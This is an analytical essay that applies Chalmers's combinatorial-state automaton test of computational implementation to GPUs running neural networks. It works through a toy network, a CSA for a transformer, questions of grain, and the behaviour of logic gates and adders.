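# Does a GPU running a neural network implement the network's computation? The combinatorial-state test applied

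## What does the test require, and what is it applied to?

Implementation is the relation between a computation, which is a mathematical object, and a physical system that carries it out. A pocket calculator implements addition, but a stone presumably does not. The difference is hard to state, and philosophers have proposed several rival accounts of it. David Chalmers gave one of the most widely discussed in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). On his account, a physical system implements a computation when the causal relations among its separate parts mirror the computation's rules, including rules that a particular run never uses.

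A neural network is a computation that turns some numbers into others through multiplications and additions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural networks, and most of them run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many arithmetic operations at once. A GPU that runs a network might not implement it under Chalmers's conditions, because the chip consists of circuits for general arithmetic and no part of it is built to be a particular neuron. Whether it does implement the network matters most to people who think that having a mind depends on having the right causal organisation.

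### Putnam's rock

Chalmers was replying to an argument in an appendix to Hilary Putnam's *Representation and Reality* (1988). Putnam had helped to found functionalism, the view that mental states are computational or functional states. By 1988 he thought it had failed, because "[e]very ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Hemmo and Shenker, 2022, *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*).

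A finite-state automaton is a list of states and a table that gives the next state for each. It is inputless if nothing outside it affects which state comes next. Putnam's example has two states, A and B, which alternate forever.

Putnam assumes that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps altering it. We can divide the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 into one-minute stages, s1 to s7, each containing every exact state the rock passes through in that minute. The stages do not overlap, because no exact state recurs. We can then define a physical state a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and a physical state b as "s2 or s4 or s6". If we label a with A and b with B, the rock goes through ABABABA over the seven minutes, as the table requires.

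Nothing about the rock favours this labelling over another. Hemmo and Shenker illustrate this with a system that passes through eight states. One assignment of ones and zeros turns its history into 10101010, and another turns it into 11110000. With enough stages and free choice of labels, this method works for any automaton without inputs. If having a mind consisted in implementing some such automaton, the rock would have a mind too. Putnam concluded that minds cannot consist in computation.

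The argument relies on a lax standard called the simple mapping account. On this account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes it, a system performs a computation if its physical states map onto the computational states and the transitions between them match. John Searle reached a similar conclusion with a less rigorous argument, claiming that under the right interpretation the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar. More recently, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends the worry, treating computation as an observer-dependent description of physical processes with no causal power of its own.

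### Why states need parts

Chalmers objects that in Putnam's construction, state b merely happens to follow state a. An implementation needs what he calls a strong conditional: if the system were in state a, however it got there, it would go into state b. This connection has to be lawful, though he allows that one might exempt extraordinary circumstances. He does not rest his objection on whether "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" is a real state of a rock, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule it out.

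The rock fails this requirement. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a rock warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3, and someone labels these temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1. But a rock at temperature T in the evening may well cool instead of warming to T+1. Putnam offered a proof that a determines b, but it relies on knowing the conditions at the rock's boundary throughout the following interval. Chalmers replies that this is close to assuming the result, because fixing everything that will act on the rock in the next minute also fixes its next state.

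Putnam's labelling also leaves out transitions that do not occur. Suppose the automaton's table contains A → B, B → A, C → D and D → E. A run that starts in A never reaches C, so the labelling assigns nothing to C. But an automaton is defined by its whole table. The rock matches only a trace, the sequence of states on one particular run, and many different automata can share a trace.

After appearing to refute Putnam's argument, Chalmers repairs it. He assumes the system has a clock, a part that reliably passes through a sequence of states whatever its surroundings do, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. The system's state is then a pair, [clock, dial]. He labels the successive clock states with the dial at 1 as the automaton's run from state A. If that run leaves out state C, he labels the clock states with the dial at 2 as the run from C, and continues until every state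 of the automaton has a label. The clock needs an endless supply of states, which Chalmers does not think unrealistic. Every strong conditional then holds, including those for transitions that do not occur, so a system with a clock and a dial implements every inputless automaton.

Chalmers blames the problem on inputless automata, whose structure amounts to a few chains of states that end in loops. Inputs add branching, which makes the trick harder but still possible. A device with a dial and a record of all the inputs it has received implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. Suppose one machine outputs zero whatever it receives, and another works out whether the number it receives is prime and then outputs zero either way. By this standard, the first machine implements the second once it has a dial and a record of its inputs. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive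 and traces it to the automaton's states, which are labels with no internal structure. The states of real computers and brains have parts that interact.

### The definition

A combinatorial-state automaton, or CSA, is an automaton whose state is a list of components, [S¹, …, Sⁿ]. Each component can take a finite number of values, its substates, and each has its own rule, which gives its next value from the present list and the present inputs. Chalmers's definition of 1996 then runs, in slightly plainer words:

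> A physical system implements a CSA if we can divide the system's internal state into substates [s¹, …, sⁿ] and find a mapping f from the physical values of each sʲ to the values of the corresponding component Sʲ, with similar mappings for inputs and outputs, such that the system follows every transition rule of the CSA. The system follows a rule ([I¹, …, Iᵏ], [S¹, …, Sⁿ]) → ([S′¹, …, S′ⁿ], [O¹, …, Oˡ]) if, whenever its input and internal state map to the left-hand side, they cause it to enter an internal state and produce an output that map to the right-hand side.

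The mapping works component by component, so the physical state of the system's third part alone must determine the third value. Many physical states may map to the same value, as when any voltage within a certain band counts as a 1. The words "every transition" include transitions in the table that the system never actually makes, and "causes" means that the strong conditional must hold. Chalmers's earlier version, in *On Implementing a Computation*, makes the causal requirement more explicit with "reliably causes". He expects further restrictions on how inputs and outputs are mapped but does not specify them.

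The distinct-region condition requires each component of the CSA to correspond to its own separate physical region. Chalmers stipulates it but grants that there may be other ways to secure independence. Some such condition is needed. Suppose a CSA has one component with 7 values and one with 10, and a single dial has 70 positions. One could define "the first component is 3" as any of ten dial positions and "the second component is 1" as any of seven, with exactly one position in both sets. The dial would then count as having two components, although it has only one moving part. If such definitions were allowed, a CSA would be no harder to implement than an automaton with unstructured states, and the gain from using a CSA would be lost.

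In many CSAs, a component's next value depends on only a few others. For these CSAs, Chalmers allows a restricted conditional, which says that if those few components are in the specified substates and the relevant inputs arrive, the dependent component goes into the right next substate. Neural networks, if described as CSAs, are of this kind because each unit takes its inputs from a definite set of other units. Chalmers names neural networks among the formalisms his account covers.

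### A network small enough to check

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a simple function. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. A unit's activation is the value it takes for a particular input. A forward pass is one computation of the output from the input, layer by layer, with the weights unchanged.

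Here is a network with two inputs, two units in the middle and one output:

h1 = max(0, 2·x1 − x2)  
h2 = max(0, −x1 + 3·x2)  
y = h1 − h2

The weights are 2, −1, −1 and 3 in the first layer and 1 and −1 in the second. The function max(0, …) replaces negative sums with zero. The inputs x1 and x2 are whole numbers from 0 to 3, which gives 16 pairs. Each cell below contains h1 and h2, then y.

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 | x2 = 2 | x2 = 3 |
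|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 3 → −3 | 0, 6 → −6 | 0, 9 → −9 |
| x1 = 1 | 2, 0 → 2 | 1, 2 → −1 | 0, 5 → −5 | 0, 8 → −8 |
| x1 = 2 | 4, 0 → 4 | 3, 1 → 2 | 2, 4 → −2 | 1, 7 → −6 |
| x1 = 3 | 6, 0 → 6 | 5, 0 → 5 | 4, 3 → 1 | 3, 6 → −3 |

The definition covers all 16 input pairs, and a single run shows only one cell of the table. Suppose a device is given (2, 1) and produces 3 and 1 in the middle and 2 at the end. That is the right trace for this network, but a network with h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 − x2) produces the same trace. Given (3, 1), the original network produces 5, 0 and 5, while the other produces 4, 2 and 2. Their traces match for only two of the 16 pairs, (0, 0) and (2, 1). A strip of film that shows 3, 1 and 2 in succession also has the right trace for (2, 1), but it would show the same numbers if the input changed.

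The test also covers combinations of values that no input produces. Over the 16 inputs, h1 takes every whole value from 0 to 6 and h2 every whole value from 0 to 9, which makes 70 combinations, but only 16 of them arise. For example, no input gives h1 = 6 together with h2 = 9. The rule for y still gives −3 for that combination, and the strong conditional applies however h1 and h2 came to hold those values. If we take h1, h2 and y as the components (other choices are possible, and how finely to divide the system is a separate question), the local version of the test requires 16 conditionals for h1, 16 for h2 and 70 for y, or 102 in all.

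Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, uses counts like this to argue that few physical systems pass. He estimates that a CSA with 1,000 components and 10 values each imposes at least 10^1000 constraints, and that an arbitrary set of states has less than a one in (10^1000)^(10^1000) chance of meeting them. The same calculation for the little network gives a chance of about one in 10^114, if y can take any of its 16 values from −9 to 6.

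Those odds make the definition look better than it is, because they apply only if someone fixes the labels before looking at what the device does. Putnam's method is to choose the labels afterwards. In the 1996 paper, Chalmers describes a way to cheat in which every component stores a complete copy of all the previous components and inputs, and someone then labels each stored record with whatever value the CSA requires. He answers that the records would grow exponentially. With three components, they triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times their original length.

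That is a good answer for long computations, but the example network takes only two steps, so the cheat needs little hardware. Suppose one part copies both inputs, a second part copies them again, and a third copies the contents of the first two, which takes only eight on-off switches. Label the first part's record (2, 1) as "h1 = 3", the second part's as "h2 = 1", the third part's combined record as "y = 2", and so on through the list. All 102 conditionals then hold, in three separate regions, including the one for h1 = 6 and h2 = 9, although the device does no multiplication. Requiring y to appear in a form agreed beforehand would rule out this device, but adding a stored table of answers would satisfy that requirement, and the labels for h1 and h2 would still be attached to mere copies of the inputs.

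In a deep network, the copying device's records again become very long. With 30 layers of 1,000 units, each connected to all units in the layer before, they would grow a thousandfold at every layer and end up about 10^90 times longer. The device is therefore too large to undermine verdicts about large models, but it can still undermine those about toy networks. Chalmers wanted to exclude copying devices on principle, perhaps by requiring one uniform mechanism behind each transition, but left the details for later. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, similarly objects that finite CSAs without inputs have trivial implementations much like those CSAs were meant to exclude. Networks have inputs, so his objection does not apply to them as it stands, but the problem of the copying device does. Because a GPU performs the multiplications that the device skips,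 this problem matters less for whether a GPU passes than for how much passing alone establishes.

### Language models and the chips that run them

A language model differs from the example in size and wiring, but its basic operations are of the same kind. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers. The lists pass through many layers of a network, now usually a transformer, in which some units combine information from different positions in the text. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes the forward pass of such a model as a single sweep from the input tokens to a prediction. The prediction is a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A short program picks one of the high-scoring tokens and adds it to the text, and the model makes another forward pass over the longer text to get the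 next token. A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes. Companies that run these models usually batch requests from many users and process them together in each pass.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) starts from Chalmers's account of implementation and tries to sharpen it with the theory of causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a more detailed one. Its examples are mostly deep neural networks, and the question is typically whether a network implements some simpler algorithm. The network is the implementing system in those cases, whereas here it is the computation that the GPU may or may not implement.

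The physical side begins with transistors, which are switches that a voltage turns on or off. A large GPU has tens of billions or more. Small groups of transistors form logic gates, and gates form the larger parts. The arithmetic units multiply and add, and the registers are small stores inside the processor that hold the numbers in use. Main memory is far larger and slower, and holds the network's weights. On the biggest GPUs, it sits in separate chips next to the processor. The GPU runs a forward pass as a series of kernels, which are programs that run in many parallel threads, each doing the same operations on different numbers. One kernel might perform a single matrix multiplication, which is most of the computation in a layer.

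To compute h1 for the input (2, 1), a thread could load the weights 2 and −1 and the inputs 2 and 1 from memory into registers. An arithmetic unit multiplies 2 by 2 and puts 4 into a register. It then multiplies −1 by 1 and adds the product to get 3. Summing products into one number is called a reduction, and in a large model it can involve thousands of terms. A comparison with zero leaves 3 unchanged, and the thread writes it to memory. Another thread may compute h2 at the same time, or the same thread may compute it afterward in the same registers. When the layer is finished, the next kernel reads the results and starts computing y.

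Some writers think this way of working already settles the question. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) holds that the causal structure of the hardware is "fundamentally different" from that of the algorithm it implements, because the algorithm may have dense mutual dependencies while the hardware pushes data in one direction through common circuits. On Chalmers's use of "implement", this claim cannot be right as it stands, because hardware that implements an algorithm must have the algorithm's dependencies somewhere in the chip, at some level of description. If the causal structures really differ at the grain of the algorithm's own components, the hardware does not implement the algorithm, however useful its outputs are. Whether it does depends on what one counts as the network's parts and where in the chip one looks for them.

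### What a pass would and would not establish

Chalmers wanted a strict account of implementation as a basis for the thesis of computational sufficiency, which holds that for some computations, anything that implements them has a mind. If rocks implemented every computation, the thesis would absurdly imply that rocks have minds. A demanding and objective standard for implementation at least lets the thesis make a definite claim.

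Chalmers argues for the thesis in two steps. First, a CSA specifies only a pattern of causal interaction among parts, so any two systems that implement the same CSA share that pattern. Second, he argues that mental properties depend only on this pattern, except for those that involve the environment, such as knowledge, since a person can only know what is true. To support the second step, he supposes the opposite, that experience also depends on what a system is made of. We could then install a silicon circuit beside a matching neural one in someone's brain and flip a switch between them, and the person's experience of red might turn to blue and back. Because the causal pattern stays the same, the person's behaviour and functional states would not change, so they could not remark on anything odd. Chalmers finds this absurd. Those who do not will accept only the first step, and for them the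 verdict on a GPU applies only to its computation, not to its mental properties.

Even for those who accept both steps, passing the test establishes little. Every physical system implements the automaton with one state, and most implement one that alternates between two. Digestion implements some computation, but as Chalmers points out, a workstation could implement the same one without digesting anything. The thesis requires a system to implement one of the right computations, and the definition of implementation doesn't specify which those are. Chalmers also expects a single machine to implement many computations at once, and suggests that if two of them were each sufficient for a mind, the machine would support two minds. A GPU that passes the test for a language model would pass on the same grounds for the network with h1 and h2, which is three lines of arithmetic that nobody has proposed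 can think.

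## What are a network's states and steps?

The example network's equations relate five numbers, x1, x2, h1, h2 and y, and contain nothing about time, whereas a CSA moves from state to state. Testing whether a GPU implements the network therefore requires turning the equations into a CSA first. There are several ways to do this, and they place different requirements on the hardware.

### The example network as a CSA

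The inputs are x1 and x2, and the obvious components are h1, h2 and y. Since y has to wait for h1 and h2, we need a fourth component, the phase p, which is 1 when the first layer is due and 2 when the second is due. If a prime marks a component's next value, the rules are:

p′ = 2 if p = 1, and 1 if p = 2  
h1′ = max(0, 2·x1 − x2) if p = 1, and h1 if p = 2  
h2′ = max(0, −x1 + 3·x2) if p = 1, and h2 if p = 2  
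y′ = y if p = 1, and h1 − h2 if p = 2

Suppose the machine has just processed the input (3, 0), which leaves 6, 0 and 6 in its components, and now receives (2, 1).

| | p | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (2, 1) arrives | 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| After the first step | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| After the second step | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the middle row, h1 and h2 belong to the new input and y still belongs to the old one. This mix is allowed because every component of a CSA has some value at every step, and the rule for y keeps its value unchanged until the step that updates it.

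Requiring a component to keep its value constrains the hardware. A chip that used y's store for something else while the first layer was running would break the rule, even if it put the right answer there in the end. We could instead give each component an extra value, "blank", and require the machine to clear the component's store whenever it is not in use. The chip would still have to physically clear y's store, because we could not count whatever it contains as blank while p = 1. The value of y must depend only on y's region, and the phase is stored elsewhere.

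Adding the phase raises the number of conditionals from 102 to 137. The original 102 cover the turns of h1, h2 and y. Keeping their values takes 7 more for h1, 10 for h2 and 16 for y, and the phase itself takes 2.

On their own, the 102 belong to a different machine, in which every component changes at every step, as on a production line. If it receives (3, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 0) on successive steps, h1 and h2 respond to each input immediately, and y gives the outputs 6, 2 and 0 one step later. This machine translates the equations equally well, but a GPU that finishes one layer's kernel before starting the next is closer to the version with a phase.

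### A transformer as a CSA

In a transformer, the numbers at one position in the text also depend on earlier positions, through an operation called attention. For each position, a layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query at the newest position with the keys at every position so far. It then adds up the values from those positions, giving more weight to the ones whose keys match better. Keys and values from earlier positions do not change when the text grows, so the software usually stores them instead of recomputing them for every new token.

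A CSA for this computation needs a component for the token at each position and one for each number that each layer produces at that position. It also needs components for the stored keys and values, and for the score of every token in the vocabulary. Two more components record the phase and how many positions the model has processed.

In the first phase, the network converts each new token into an initial list of numbers. The layers then run in order. A layer's outputs at a new position depend on the previous layer's outputs at that position and on the keys and values the layer has stored for earlier positions. After the last layer, the network computes token scores, then chooses a token. The chosen token goes into the next free position, and the cycle returns to the first phase. On the first pass, the new positions hold the user's whole prompt, which arrives as input. On each later pass,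 the only new position holds the token just chosen.

Because the stored keys and values are components of this CSA, the rules above require the next scores to change accordingly if someone alters a stored key but leaves the text alone. If software kept only the text and recomputed all the keys at every pass, the alteration would not affect its scores. It would therefore not implement this CSA, although it would compute the same function in undisturbed use. It would implement a different CSA, whose only lasting state between passes is the text.

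Programs often choose the next token at random, with probabilities that they calculate from the scores. Chalmers's rules can cover this choice if we treat the random number as another input, because each combination of state and input then has exactly one next value, as the rules require. Rescorla (2016), in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, also confines himself to deterministic models. He considers the extension to random ones straightforward, but a language model doesn't need it if the random number is an input. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. We give the first token the interval from 0 to 0.6, the second the interval from 0.6 to 0.9, and the third the rest. If the random number is 0.72, the machine must choose the second token. The strong conditional also covers the numbers that did not come up, so if the number had been 0.95, the machine would have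 had to choose the third.

A 32-bit random number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so this input is finite, as the definition requires. The activations must be finite too, and on a real chip they are. If the software calculates its random numbers from a starting value, we can treat the generator as another component with its own rule. Anyone who thinks the network ends at the scores can leave out the choice of token, and each new token is then an input from outside.

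### Counting the components

Qwen3-8B is a small model whose weights Alibaba released in 2025. Its published configuration gives 36 layers, which pass 4,096 numbers per position from one to the next. For each position, a layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each. The vocabulary has 151,936 entries. For a text of up to 1,000 tokens, the CSA just described has these components:

| Components | Arithmetic | Number |
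|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Initial lists and layer outputs | 1,000 × (1 + 36) × 4,096 | 151,552,000 |
| Stored keys and values | 1,000 × 36 × (8 + 8) × 128 | 73,728,000 |
| Scores | 151,936 | 151,936 |
| Phase and number of positions processed | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 225,432,938 |

The total depends on which values get their own components. Once the model has processed a position, later rules use only its keys and values, not its layer outputs. A machine that reads the prompt one token at a time can therefore reuse a single set of layer-output components for every position, which reduces the total to about 74 million. Each layer also has an inner stage of 12,288 units, which researchers often call the model's neurons. Giving each of them a component at every position adds 442 million to the original total, making about 668 million, and each layer then takes at least two steps.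 Whether to count the weights as components is a separate question, and doing so would add some 8 billion more.

These all describe the same network, and someone who asks whether a GPU implements "the network" could mean any of them. The range from 74 to 668 million also omits the largest choice, because all of these CSAs have at least one step per layer.

### Three grains

The grain of a CSA is how finely it divides a computation into components and steps. The example network is small enough to write out at three grains.

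In the coarsest description, the whole forward pass is one step. The only component is y, and its rule is y′ = max(0, 2·x1 − x2) − max(0, −x1 + 3·x2). This needs 16 conditionals, one for each input pair. Without h1 and h2, the hardware needs no inner layer and can pass the test by looking up y in a list of 16 stored answers.

If each step computes one layer, we get the CSA with the phase and its 137 conditionals. One part of the device must then vary as h1 does, another must vary as h2 does, and y must depend on both.

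With one arithmetic operation per step, the network becomes nine operations:

a = 2·x1, b = −1·x2, c = a + b, h1 = max(0, c)  
d = −1·x1, e = 3·x2, g = d + e, h2 = max(0, g)  
y = h1 − h2

Each result is a component, and the phase now has nine values. The inputs must stay in place until the four multiplications are done. The components need 141 conditionals for their turns and 576 to keep their values during other operations. The phase needs 9 more, for a total of 726.

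| Grain | Components | Steps per pass | Conditionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pass | y | 1 | 16 |
| Layer | h1, h2, y, phase | 2 | 137 |
| Operation | nine results, phase | 9 | 726 |

A device can pass at one grain and fail at a finer one. Suppose a chip computes 2·x1 − x2 by subtracting x2 from x1 and then adding x1 again. It gets h1 right for every input, so it can pass at the layer grain. But none of its internal results depends on x2 alone, so nothing in it can correspond to b, and it fails at the operation grain. A GPU that performs all four multiplications at once also fails the nine-step version, in which only one result may change at a time. It could pass a four-step version in which independent operations happen together. In a large network, where a single sum has thousands of terms, someone writing the CSA also has to decide whether partial sums count as components.

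A machine that passes the test at a fine grain also passes at coarser ones, provided that we check it only at the right moments. The nine-step machine goes through the states of the layer-by-layer machine if we check it each time a layer is complete, and it satisfies the rule for y if we check it only at the end of each pass. Chalmers applies the same point to brains, which implement different automata depending on which part we consider and in how much detail.

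Qwen3-8B takes one step at the coarsest grain and 38 steps by layers to get from the tokens to the scores. By operations, it takes roughly 15 billion steps for each new token, because about 7.6 billion weights are each used in one multiplication and one addition. Unlike in the example, nobody could build the list of stored answers, because there are more than 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Any real device that passes at the coarsest grain must therefore have some kind of inner structure. But the whole-pass CSA puts no condition on that structure, so a device with nothing corresponding to the 36 layers would pass if its scores were right.

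### Can a CSA represent an algorithm?

The one-step machine illustrates a general complaint about CSAs. Brown (2004), in *Implementation and indeterminacy*, objects that CSAs can perform any computation in a single step and do not represent algorithms clearly. Brown repeats both points in the 2012 paper and concludes that the CSA is not a computational model in the usual sense.

The definition of a CSA places no limit on how complicated a component's rule can be. For example, a CSA could have ten components, each containing a number, and a rule that puts the smallest number in the first component, the next smallest in the second, and so on. This CSA sorts the list in one step, so a programmer couldn't use it to find out whether a machine sorts by swapping neighbours or by merging short sorted lists.

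Brown also objects that, without further restrictions, CSAs could "compute" uncomputable functions, which no program can calculate. This matters less for networks on chips, because Chalmers keeps to finite CSAs, and the rules of a finite CSA always fit in a table, however long.

The single-step objection is more serious, and moving to the layer grain does not remove it. At that grain, the rule for just one of Qwen3-8B's 4,096 layer outputs includes all of the attention and millions of multiplications in one step. In the example network, h1's region could satisfy its rule by looking up one of 16 answers in a table, without multiplying anything. The same problem remains at the level of single operations, because in a CSA the rule for 2·x1 is also just a table.

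Chalmers gives an answer in his 2012 paper on the foundations of cognitive science. To say what it takes to implement a Turing machine, which has a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, he redescribes it as a CSA. Some of the CSA's components give the state of the head, and each square of the tape has its own component. Chalmers thinks the same can be done for other formalisms. This may require arbitrary decisions, such as whether writing a symbol and moving the head count as one transition or two, but he says "little rests on the decisions we make". Sprevak (2012) quotes the main passage in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*.

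On this view, the algorithm comes from the Turing machine or the program, and the CSA specifies what a physical system has to do to implement it. The one-step sorter translates the function of sorting, which doesn't contain an algorithm, so a programmer who cares about merging should translate a merging program instead. This seems to me the right way to use CSAs, but it means we can't use the formalism alone to determine which steps a computation has.

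Sprevak doubts that even the translation from Turing machines to CSAs is faithful. It may preserve which outputs follow from which inputs but lose something about the method, such as the difference between data and control. A Turing machine keeps the symbols on its tape separate from the head states that govern what happens to them. In a CSA, both are just components. The same distinction was lost above when the phase p joined h1, h2 and y, since nothing in the definition marks p as the component that controls the others.

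This loss is minor for judging a GPU, because the rules still make h1 depend on p in the right way, and a chip has to satisfy all of them whether or not anyone labels p as control. Chalmers's remark that the decisions matter little is harder to accept. It may be true of writing a symbol and moving the head, but treating the example network's pass as one step removes h1 and h2 and cuts the number of conditionals from 137 to 16. His answer to Brown therefore works only after someone has chosen which description of the network to translate.

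### Does anything favour the layers?

People who work with networks nearly always describe them layer by layer, and the way training works may justify this. Training uses the activations to calculate how each weight affects the error, then changes the weight accordingly. If the example network's output for (2, 1) were too high by 1, the correction to the weight between h1 and y would be proportional to h1, which is 3. The activations therefore helped determine the trained network's weights, which counts against a description that omits the activations.

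But it does not count in favour of layers over operations. The same calculation also depends on whether the sum 2·x1 − x2 was positive before the comparison with zero, and that sum is a component only at the finer grain. Training also happened in the past, while the strong conditional concerns what a system would do now. The example network has two layers even though nobody trained it.

The text of the program is another candidate. Code for a network typically defines its layers one after another, so it at least records what the programmer had in mind. But one line may call for an entire layer, and the line doesn't settle whether that is one step or a million. Rescorla discusses a similar ambiguity. A memory location in a model of a computer could be a fixed place in the machine or an address whose physical place changes. He argues that scientific practice leaves this open for most such models,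 and that people can stipulate whichever reading suits their purposes.

Which states and steps matter depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know why a model gave a wrong answer will probably look at the activations, layer by layer. An engineer looking for a numerical fault needs to look at the operations, and a customer may care only about the output. Most claims about what happens inside a network are about activations, which is a good reason to test GPUs at the level of layers.

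Our interests select which states and steps we ask about, but they don't determine whether a chip implements them. If implementation depended on our beliefs and interests, Sprevak warns, computation could not explain minds in terms that are not already mental. Rescorla compares a model to a recipe. What "add salt" means depends on how people use the words, but whether the cook has added salt does not. Similarly, once someone has specified the CSA with h1, h2, y and p, whether a chip satisfies its 137 conditionals is a fact about the chip.

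Rescorla disagrees with Chalmers about whether a matching causal structure is always enough for implementation. He imagines an engineer who builds an elevator that never moves. Where the architect's design calls for a change of floor, a red light goes on or off instead. The machine has the right causal structure but does not implement the design, because the design is about floors. The equations for h1 and h2 are only about numbers, so this objection adds no requirement for the middle of the network. It might add one at the input and output, if someone insists that a language model has to take in and produce actual text.

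Choosing a grain by purpose works less well for deciding whether a network has a mind, because the answer should not depend on what someone wants to explain. Chalmers considers a principle that would select a grain. If a system implements two automata, each sufficient for its behaviour, and the more detailed one implements the simpler one, then under this principle the system's mental properties come from the simpler one and the remaining detail is irrelevant. But any two automata with unstructured states and the same behaviour implement a common, simpler automaton, so systems that behave alike would have the same mental properties whatever went on inside them. Chalmers concludes that anyone who wants to avoid this result must reject either the principle or the idea that such automata are the basis of minds.

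He prefers CSAs, but switching to them is not enough for networks. The whole-pass machine is also a CSA, it is sufficient for the network's behaviour, and the layer-by-layer machine implements it. If the principle held for CSAs too, the inner layers would be irrelevant detail. People who think the inner layers matter to whether a network has a mind therefore have to reject the principle, and they need a reason to stop at layers instead of going on to single multiplications.

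## Do transistors and registers behave as the test demands?

At every grain, a network's CSA has components that take definite values at definite steps, but the voltages on a chip vary continuously. So before looking for h1 on a GPU, we have to check whether the chip has components of the right kind and whether they follow exact rules. The answer is the same whether the GPU is running a neural network or drawing a video game.

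### From voltages to bits

A digital circuit represents a bit (0 or 1) by the voltage on a wire. Suppose the power supply provides 0.8 volts. The designers might count anything below 0.3 volts as 0 and anything above 0.5 as 1, and assign no value to the range in between. These ranges are the lowest level of the mapping from physical states to formal ones. They discard almost everything about the wire, including whether it is at 0.72 or 0.76 volts, how warm it is and how much current flows through it.

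The voltages above 0.5 are grouped under one label, and the next part of the circuit responds to all of them in the same way. Putnam also groups several physical states when he counts s1, s3, s5 and s7 as one state of the rock, but those states have no such effect in common. A NOT gate, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, consists of two transistors. One connects the output wire to the power supply when the input is low, and the other connects it to ground when the input is high. An input of either 0.72 or 0.76 volts turns the second transistor on and the first off, so the output drops almost to zero. Small disturbances therefore shrink from gate to gate instead of adding up.

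A NAND gate has four transistors. Two are connected in series between the output and ground, so the output is 0 only if both inputs are 1. The other two provide separate paths to the power supply, so the output is 1 if either input is 0. Engineers can build any logical function from NAND gates alone.

### One adder in all eight cases

A one-bit adder takes three bits: a and b, which come from the same position in two numbers, and c, the carry from the position to the right. It produces a sum bit s and a new carry k. A few gates with three intermediate wires are enough:

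p = 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1  
g = 1 if a and b are both 1  
q = 1 if p and c are both 1  
s = 1 if exactly one of p and c is 1  
k = 1 if g or q is 1

| a | b | c | p | g | q | s | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
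| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Five such adders in a row can add five-bit numbers. For the inputs (2, 1), the example network has to add 4 and −1 to get h1. In the usual notation for whole numbers, 4 is 00100 and −1 is 11111. From right to left, the five adders produce 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which makes 00011, or 3. The last carry is discarded.

This addition uses only three of the eight rows, those that start 010, 110 and 011, so a recording of it would contain nothing about the other five. The adder follows those five too, because the same transistors that produced these results would also connect the output wires to the supply or to ground in those cases. Each of the five rules has two inputs and so imposes four conditionals, or 20 in all. The eight rows cover 19 of them. The last applies when g and q are both 1, which no input produces. If a fault forced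 both wires to 1, the gate would still make k a 1, as its rule requires.

The relabelling that let the copying device pass also does not work on the adder, because it needs every part to keep a complete record of its inputs. The wire p is 1 both when a = 0 and b = 1 and when a = 1 and b = 0, so no one could recover the inputs from it.

Suppose a defect keeps g at 0 in the third adder from the right. Adding 1 and 2 still gives 3, because that adder receives only zeros. But 4 + (−1) loses a carry and gives 11011, which is −5. The circuit produces the right trace for many additions but still fails the test.

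### The clock and what happens between its ticks

A storage cell can consist of two NOT gates in a loop, each receiving the other's output. If the first outputs 1, the second outputs 0, which keeps the first at 1, and the cell stays that way until other transistors force it to change. A register is a row of such cells, often 32. Main memory keeps each bit as electric charge, which leaks away, so circuits have to read and rewrite every bit many times a second to satisfy even a rule like y′ = y, which only requires a component to keep its value.

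The clock is a signal that switches back and forth more than a billion times a second on current GPUs. At each tick, certain storage cells copy whatever is on their input wires and hold it until the next tick. The gates between these cells need time to settle. In the simplest design, the carry in the sum of 4 and −1 moves from one adder to the next, and if all carries start at 0, the output wires may show 11011 and then 10011 before they reach 00011. Read as numbers, these are −5, −13 and 3. The voltages on the wires also pass through the range between 0.3 and 0.5 volts, where the wires have no value.

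The mapping leaves all of this out and assigns values only at the ticks. Chalmers treats time as discrete for simplicity and thinks this makes no difference. In a chip, the clock is a physical part of the system and determines which voltages can affect later states, so there is a physical reason to assign values at the ticks, though someone might suspect that choosing when to look is another way to choose labels afterwards. If the designers have left enough time between ticks for the slowest path to settle, no storage cell ever copies the −5 or the −13.

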